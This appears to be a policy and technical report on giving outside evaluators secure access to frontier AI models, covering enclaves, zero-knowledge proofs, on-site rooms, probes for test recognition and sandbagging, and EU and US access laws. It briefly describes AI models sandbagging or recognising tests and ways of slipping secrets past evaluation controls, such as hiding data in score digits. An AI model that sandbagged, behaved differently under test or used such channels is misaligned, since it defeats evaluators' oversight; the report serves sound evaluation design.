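A pilot with confidential weights and prompts followed in August 2026. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced that outsiders had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave. AVERI used prompts from the benchmark consortium MLCommons that no model had processed before, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or responses. This prevents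 Google from training its next model on the test.

The protection against Google was weaker than "double-blind" suggests. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, acknowledge that some of Google's code for running the model stayed proprietary, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all of it. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, and the enclave ran in Google's cloud. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system to confirm its fingerprint. The arrangement makes an accidental leak of the prompts into training data much less likely, but evaluators who suspected Google of cheating would still have had to trust the company at several points.

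The pilot was also small, and its evaluators had black-box access, meaning they only sent prompts and read answers. The model ran on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, whereas a trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter would need 25 times as much for its weights alone. Spreading a model over many chips creates new risks, because the timing of messages between chips can reveal information about the model.

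### White-box tools inside an enclave

A separate trial in 2026 used white-box tools in an enclave, but on a model that anyone can download. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes how the Brussels think tank Pour Demain ran vLLM-Lens on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, across eight H200 chips. The trial used the platform of McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, which sells enclave services. The enclave slowed this white-box work by about 33%, compared with 7% for ordinary queries.

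The difference arises because an enclave encrypts the traffic between the main processor and the graphics chips. In normal use, the processor records a sequence of instructions once and then replays it with one command per token. The tools that copy out activations don't work during a replay, so the processor has to send every instruction separately through the encrypted link.

Losing the replay slows a run more than the enclave does. In one set of measurements, a run took 0.45 seconds with ordinary software and no enclave, 1.57 seconds with the white-box tools, and 2.17 seconds with the tools inside an enclave. *vLLM-Lens* reports a slowdown of only about 20% from its tools, probably because that test processed many requests together. Either slowdown is tolerable for an evaluation, which involves far fewer queries than a public product. For ordinary queries with long inputs, Hazy Research's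 *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reports an enclave delay of less than 1% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

Evaluators can't attach their usual tools to a running enclave. As Anthropic explains in a paper on confidential inference, enclaves disable debugging features so that nobody can monitor or alter what runs inside. Developers therefore have to build the white-box tools into the approved software from the start.

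*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (ICML 2026) describes such a design, which it calls a "glass-box" architecture. It combines an enclave with a standard interface for the evaluators' measurements and a controlled exit that limits how much information can leave. The paper considers the enclave technology ready for production, and large companies already use it. *OpenPcc* (2026) notes that Apple and Google run customer AI services on similar principles, though it finds design flaws in both. But according to the glass-box paper, the measurement interface still has to be built and tested. Pour Demain's trial is a step towards that. None of these pilots ran white-box tools in an enclave on a closed frontier model, which is the remaining step.

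### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that it computed a result correctly without revealing the weights it used. The developer first publishes a commitment *c*, a short code that fixes the weights *W* without disclosing them. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, it then proves that

there is a W such that Commit(W) = c and f(W, x) = y

where *f* is the model's computation. The statement could equally concern a probe's score. If the developer changed a single weight or faked the answer, it couldn't produce a valid proof. Evaluators therefore don't have to trust the developer's servers or anyone's chips.

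Proofs used to be far too slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a proof system that took 388 seconds to prove one run of the small model Llama-2-7B, although checking the proof took only 2.4 seconds. *Sable* (2026) compares systems by proving time per parameter and token, which is 30.2 trillionths of a second for zkLLM and 0.56 trillionths for the newer FlashProve. Part of that difference comes from FlashProve's faster chip.

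Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, and evaluators want proofs for 10,000 queries of 1,000 tokens each. At FlashProve's rate, this would take one chip about six and a half days, compared with almost a year at zkLLM's. With 100 chips, FlashProve would finish in under two hours. Proofs are becoming practical for a fixed set of short tests. But an agent's transcript may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the proving time per token rises with length.

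Faster methods can give up some secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI* also describes a method that commits to a whole run in 5.8 milliseconds and then proves only a sample of it, but the proof includes some of the model's weights. For claims about training, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proofs that took 16 to 131 seconds for models with up to 13 billion parameters, on a challenge of only 512 tokens.

Even if proofs were instant, the developer would normally still see the prompts, because it runs the model. The proof also covers only the model the developer committed to, which may not be the one it sells or uses internally. Proofs are also hard to use for exploratory work, because evaluators have to state each question exactly before anyone can prove the answer. They work better for confirming an important result at the end.

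### On-site rooms and AI go-betweens

The oldest method is to bring the evaluators to the model. They leave their phones and laptops outside and work on the developer's offline machines, and someone inspects anything they want to take away. Hurel and colleagues recommend such no-export environments to guard against model theft, along with session logs and security screening of staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

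A secure room is the most flexible of the four methods because evaluators can follow an unexpected lead from the model to the training code and then question an engineer. But it can't stop them from remembering what they read. It also takes a lot of people's time, and *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) counts secure facilities among the approaches that are hard to scale. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes on-site evaluation as preferable but unfeasible at the time, so it looks for ways to secure remote work. Embedded evaluators have since shown that on-site evaluation is feasible for a few people at a time.

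Outside evaluators can answer some questions about a company's records without reading them. Beers and Toner describe a project in which researchers studied the video platform Dailymotion without seeing its data. The researchers wrote their code using made-up data, and the company reviewed the code and ran it on the real records. They found that Dailymotion's recommendations didn't disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. An evaluator could use the same method to count how often an internal agent had its permissions extended, provided the company's logs were complete.

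For documents that need interpretation, *Auditor in a box* proposes running a trusted language model in a sealed environment. The model would read the confidential material and pass on only the answer to an agreed question. This could limit what human auditors learn about a training method, but the audit would depend on the language model's judgement, and a developer could plant text in the documents to mislead it.

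### Following one probe through an enclave

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a trillion-parameter model recognises their tests. They have 5,000 labelled prompts of 500 tokens each, half resembling tests and half resembling real use, and 1,000 audit conversations to score. The developer loads the weights into an enclave, and both sides check the attestation and approve the code.

The prompts arrive encrypted. As the model processes each one, the software copies the activations at one layer, 8,192 numbers per token, and averages them over the prompt. It trains a probe on the 5,000 averages, then runs the audit conversations through the model and uses the probe to score each one. The evaluators don't need to see any weights or activations.

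How much could leak depends mainly on what they take out. At two bytes per parameter, the model's weights fill two terabytes. If malicious code in the enclave hid pieces of the weights in the output, the thief would need at least this many runs to get all of them:

| What leaves the enclave after each run | Size | Runs needed to carry out the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Every activation from the 5,000 prompts | 41 GB | 49 |
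| One average per prompt | 82 MB | 24,000 |
| The trained probe | 16 KB | 122 million |
| 1,000 scores | 2 KB | 1 billion |

Limiting the output to scores therefore makes stealing the whole model this way practically impossible. But it doesn't protect small secrets, since two kilobytes can hold about 300 words, enough to describe a training method. Reviewing the evaluators' code reduces this risk. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code if the enclave confirms that those parts use only approved operations, which can't send data out. Approved arithmetic could still hide a message in the last digits of a score, so the developer should also round the scores.

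The developer could also interfere with the evaluation. It could load a weaker model, which the evaluators would notice only if they had a trustworthy fingerprint of the deployed model for comparison. Serving code that the evaluators can't inspect, like Google's in the 2026 pilot, could alter the activations before the probe reads them. A developer that hosts the enclave could also switch it off before the results came out.

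The investigators in the sandbagging game already found probe scores hard to interpret, and limits on output would make this harder because evaluators who receive only scores couldn't look at the activations behind a strange result. Evaluators could develop the probe on an open-weight model first, then examine puzzling cases from the closed model in an on-site room.

### Which tiers are safe enough today

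Ordinary interfaces already protect the weights under black-box and grey-box access, so developers don't need any of these methods for that purpose. Enclaves are useful at these tiers for keeping tests secret, but they would be a poor way to offer open-ended access to a helpful-only model, because a developer that can't see the prompts can't notice misuse. Secret prompts are much safer when both sides have fixed the test in advance and only a summary of the results leaves the enclave.

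White-box access is safe enough today for probes, steering and fine-tuning that run on the developer's own servers, if the developer reviews the code and limits the output. The weights don't move, so the remaining risk of theft comes mostly from weaknesses the company would have even without evaluators. Custom loss functions and the export of raw activations or gradients need much stricter control and are better handled in an on-site room. Sending evaluators a copy of the weights is still unsafe, but the four methods remove most of the reasons to want one.

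These judgements concern the developer's security. Evaluators who don't trust the developer have weaker options, because enclaves that would let them run white-box tests on a large closed model without relying on the developer's honesty are still unproven.

Outside-the-box access is the least protected. Counts from logs and computing records can be shared reasonably safely, but protecting training code and methods still depends on secure rooms, contracts and the discretion of the people who read them.

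A developer can also decline to use any of these methods. Beers and Toner argue that privacy, security and intellectual property are no longer conclusive excuses for refusing access. But they note that in every deployment of OpenMined's system up to then, the owner could reject any question. They suggest that legislation should require owners to comply with important research.

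## What the law can compel

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has allowed the European Commission to demand access to a general-purpose AI model and fine a company that refuses. No American statute written for frontier AI gives officials an equivalent power, although two bills in Congress would. These laws and bills seldom tie the depth of access directly to how dangerous a model is. Most set one threshold and impose the same requirements on every company above it.

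### Access under the EU's AI Act

Article 92 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can be used in anything from a chatbot to a medical tool. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may evaluate one if the company's documents are not enough to show whether the company complies with the Act. It may also investigate a systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models), particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. In either case, the Commission can request access through "APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and it can appoint outside experts to test the model. The request must state the reasons, the deadline and the fine for refusing, which can reach 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

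This wording seems broad enough to cover probes, steering and fine-tuning on the developer's servers. But Article 92 doesn't mention weights, and a company might argue that weights aren't source code because they are produced by training rather than written by engineers. The Act also largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission may have no power over a model that only the company's own engineers use.

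If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk and, where necessary, can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Article 74 gives national authorities full access to the documentation and the training and test data of high-risk systems, such as a hospital's triage program. They can demand the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after they have exhausted the tests and checks based on the data and documents or found them insufficient.

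That order makes sense for ordinary faults, since an authority checking whether the triage program treats some patients worse would usually learn more from data than from code. It works badly for hidden faults, because a program that misbehaves only on a rare trigger will pass the tests, leaving the authority no obvious reason to call them insufficient. A scale that grants deep access only after shallow tests look bad has the same circular problem.

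EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone most of the rules for high-risk AI until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay doesn't cover the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, though companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

### What counts as "appropriate" access

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, and the code of practice describes how companies that sign it will do so. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

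Appendix 3.4 of the code's safety chapter lists what evaluation teams should get. As appropriate, this includes activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, along with information such as the system prompt and relevant training data. Companies also have to consider the security risks of this access and protect against them. Appendix 3.5 requires independent outside evaluators as well as internal ones. A company can go without outside evaluators if the exemption for comparably safe models applies, or if it searched early and couldn't appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

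The required depth of access therefore depends on the meaning of "appropriate". The code defines it as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative methods that go beyond the state of the art. Charnock and colleagues believe these three standards correspond to their three access levels, so that best practice means black-box access with minimal information and only the innovative standard means white-box access.

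On that reading, a company could choose best practice and offer little more than queries, because the code joins the three standards with "or". But the access must also suit its purpose. If the purpose is to find out whether a model is sandbagging, and queries can't show that, query access isn't suitable, however common it is. This gives the AI Office a fairly good argument for demanding more access when the risk depends on something queries miss. Best practice may also rise by itself, since some companies now give evaluators far more access than they did in January 2026.

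### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly compels companies to publish and report. It covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, with the heaviest duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These larger companies must publish a safety framework and, when they release a model, disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. A company whose model no outsider had tested could meet the disclosure requirement by saying so. Fines go up to $1 million per violation.

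New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in New York's financial regulator will oversee them. Neither law gives an outside evaluator a right to examine a model.

Illinois comes closest to that. Its lawmakers passed SB 315 in May 2026, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. As GovAI quotes it, the bill requires large developers to bring in an outside party every year for an "independent audit of compliance". The auditor checks whether the company met its legal duties, not whether its model is dangerous. Those duties include publishing a framework that describes how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If the framework promised only testing through an API,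 an auditor could confirm that the company had followed it without anyone examining the model's activations. The company also hires the auditor. Still, an annual audit doesn't depend on a release or a high test score, so it avoids the circular trigger.

Congress could override state laws like these. Roll Call (2026) reported that a House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years. However, the Washington Examiner reported that the draft would leave in place the California, New York and Illinois measures discussed in its article.

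A later House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bring outside audits into federal law. It would also require Congress's own auditors to report every year on whether the audit industry remains independent of the companies it audits. The risks the bill covers include a model evading its developer's control (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor.

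### Two federal bills that reach the weights

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, has the longest list of materials that developers could have to hand over. It would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. On request, developers would have to provide materials that could include a system's code, training data, weights, and details of its architecture and training. They couldn't deploy a system without complying. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The two senators were still pressing for a vote on their AI bill a year later (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

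Senator Mark Warner's S.5061, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would require companies to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model at least 21 calendar days before release, including the weights, configuration files and software needed to run it. That period contains only 15 working days, five fewer than is appropriate for most evaluations under the EU code. A Republican objection blocked the bill in the Senate on 29 September 2026. Warner has promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

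S.5061 covers models based on their capabilities instead of their training compute. It applies to a model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. The words "could be modified" extend the bill to a model whose dangerous abilities safety training has only suppressed, but to apply them properly, someone has to try modifying the model. A new federal board would design the evaluations, but the NSA would get the weights only once the bill covered the model, so the developer would probably make the first judgement. A company that didn't look hard for hidden abilities could sincerely conclude that the bill didn't require it to give the NSA anything.

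King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) points out that the bill would not require companies to get the government's approval before releasing a model, or even to wait for the NSA to finish its tests. The agency would share guidance, which companies could ignore. In the earlier calculation of the value of deeper access, the bill would raise the chance of detecting a danger but do little to raise the chance that someone acts on it.

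### The White House's voluntary approach

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites companies to submit models for a cybersecurity review up to 30 days before release. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The Next Web notes that companies in a hurry to release products can opt out.

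The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, the day of the objection to Warner's bill. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
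- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who does the same;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The accord is wider than S.5061 because it covers training as well as release, and it gives the auditor a way to reach the board. But it creates no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". None of those four layers specifies what the auditor may see. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a finished achievement.

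| Regime | Who gets access | To what | Trigger | Does depth rise with the stakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission or its experts | The model, through APIs or other means, and source code | Unsettled compliance or a systemic risk | Partly, since the second trigger covers only models with systemic risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 74 | National authorities | Documents and data, then source code | Supervision of a high-risk system | No, it rises when earlier checks fall short |
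| EU code of practice | Outside evaluators | "Appropriate" access | A model with systemic risk, with exemptions | Possibly, depending on what is "appropriate" |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor the company hires | What a compliance audit needs | Every year | No tiers in the audit duty |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | No outside evaluator | Reports only | Releases, incidents and regular deadlines | No |
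| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | Code, data, weights, training details | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Not above the threshold |
| S.5061 | NSA | Weights and everything needed to run the model | Release of a model with dangerous capabilities | Not above the threshold |
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal reviewers | The model, for cybersecurity tests | The company volunteers | The company decides |
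| White House accord | An outside auditor or evaluator | Unspecified | Training or deploying a frontier model | No |

### Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners

GovAI cites the American rules for nuclear plants and banks as precedents for placing evaluators inside AI companies. In both industries, government inspectors can see almost everything from the start, and they inspect more often and for longer when the risk is higher.

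The operator of a nuclear power plant must accept inspectors as a condition of its licence, even if nothing has gone wrong. Federal rules require the plant to give them office space and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to the usual security and radiation precautions. Employees may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The law required this access parity decades before AI companies began to promise "employee-like access".

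The Nuclear Regulatory Commission carries out a baseline programme of inspections at every nuclear plant it oversees, and adds more when safety indicators worsen or inspectors find a serious problem. This is much less circular than giving an evaluator deeper access to a model only after the model fails an API test, because the resident inspectors who look for the first warning signs already have full access to the plant.

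The law also lets bank examiners make a "thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath. A bank normally gets a full examination every 12 months, or every 18 if it is small and healthy, while the largest national banks have examiners on site all year. A global bank poses far more danger to the economy than a local lender, but both must give examiners more than the equivalent of a query interface.

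Both criminal law and contracts protect confidential information. A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without authorisation can be imprisoned for up to a year and must be fired. It is also a crime for bank examiners to reveal the names of a bank's borrowers. A private evaluator who leaks an AI company's training methods usually risks only a lawsuit, unless the leak amounts to deliberate theft. For a year after leaving government, senior examiners can't take a job at a bank they recently supervised. GovAI suggests putting cooling-off periods in evaluators' contracts, which would have covered the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic.

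Banking law also lets a bank give its regulator a legally privileged document without losing the right to withhold it from people who sue the bank, which removes one reason to hide things from an examiner. An AI company that shows an evaluator its lawyers' assessment of an incident may have no such protection. A statute could extend the protection to documents shared with approved evaluators, and that might lead companies to disclose more than a larger fine would.

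Nuclear regulators publish inspection reports but withhold proprietary or security-sensitive details, whereas bank regulators keep their examination reports secret. The nuclear practice suits AI better, since customers and other companies need to know about a dangerous model but don't need its training code.

The comparison has limits. Unlike frontier AI, reactors change slowly in design and have detailed technical standards for inspectors to apply. Regulators can also suspend a reactor's licence, but American AI developers aren't licensed.

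### Refusal and its price

Voluntary access covers only the companies willing to give it. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups argued that voluntary commitments extend "only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked Congress to require independent audits.

A legal duty helps only if refusing costs more than complying. The EU could fine a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue up to $300 million for refusing access. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a year of refusal would cost the same developer at least $365 million. The minimum under Warner's bill is $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year, which is less than 0.4% of the developer's revenue. A company in a close race with competitors might choose to pay that to skip the review, unless the courts imposed much more than the minimum.

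Warner's bill also gives a company seven days to comply after a warning from the Attorney General. The company could release a model without telling the NSA, sell it until the warning came, then withdraw it and hand over access without paying anything. Withdrawing a model behind an API would at least end public access during the delayed review, but withdrawing an open-weight model would achieve little because people would already have downloaded it.

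### Trade secrets and the government as recipient

A company has weak legal grounds for using trade secrets to refuse an inspector, but stronger grounds for restricting what the inspector does with the information. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution. The government can still require a company to submit them as a condition of selling a regulated product, if the company knows the terms in advance. The government may owe compensation if it promises to keep the secrets confidential and then discloses them. The EU's AI Act similarly allows authorities to request only the information they strictly need, and requires them to protect it and delete it when they no longer need it.

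Surprise visits are harder to arrange in the US. The Supreme Court allows routine warrantless inspections of private business premises in only a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms dealing. Other businesses usually get a chance to contest an inspection before it happens. Congress could write a quick warrant procedure into an AI law, or make inspection a condition of a licence, as it does for nuclear reactors.

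Handing weights to the government creates a security problem that legal secrecy can't solve. Section 3 of Warner's bill, which requires access, doesn't limit how long the NSA may keep a model's weights or what else it may do with them. The NSA also spies on foreign computer networks, so it would have its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. If several companies sent it their best models, a thief who broke into its systems could steal them all at once.

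The bill would also bring more people into contact with unreleased models. The NSA would run a secure test-bed open to operators of critical infrastructure, the companies that supply their systems, independent researchers and other federal agencies. Some members of the risk board would work for AI developers, and the board could discuss proprietary business information in closed sessions. Members would have to stay out of decisions that would directly and materially benefit their employers, but they could still learn proprietary information about a rival.

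None of this is a good argument against compelling access, because a law can require access to a model without requiring a copy of it. Nuclear inspectors go to the reactor, and a statute could likewise send government testers to the developer's servers, or to an enclave once someone has shown that white-box tools work there on a large closed model. The words "make available" in Warner's bill might already allow this, although King & Spalding advise companies to prepare for the "secure transfer of sensitive model assets".

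Officials with wide discretion can also misuse it. In August 2026, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators complained of unpredictable federal oversight and opaque standards for judging a model's national security risk (Senator Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Their complaint concerned a voluntary scheme, so making access voluntary doesn't prevent arbitrary treatment. Published triggers and a right of appeal would do more to prevent it. Warner's bill lets a company contest whether it must register a model, but King & Spalding note that the bill has no process for disputes over test results.

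### Where agreements go further than statutes

Voluntary arrangements currently give some evaluators deeper access than any of these American laws would guarantee. METR's staff can talk to Anthropic's employees and follow up on what they hear, while Warner's bill would give the NSA a model's files but no right to question the engineers who trained it. Companies required to comply may also provide only what the statute lists. A legal minimum would therefore work best if it left evaluators free to negotiate for more and described the questions to answer as well as the files to deliver.

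Leading AI companies have proposed a middle course, a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. King & Spalding report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with the industry. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, which can demand records and testimony from its members and expel those that refuse. Without compulsory membership, an AI version would have the same weakness as the accord, because a company could leave when an inspection became inconvenient.

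The government can also set conditions as a customer. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Trump administration's national security policy makes testing and assurance a contract term. This requires no new statute, and losing a large defence contract may hurt a company more than a fine of $100,000 a day. But the government can bargain only with companies that want its business, and the tests it asks for will mostly concern whether the system works for the military.
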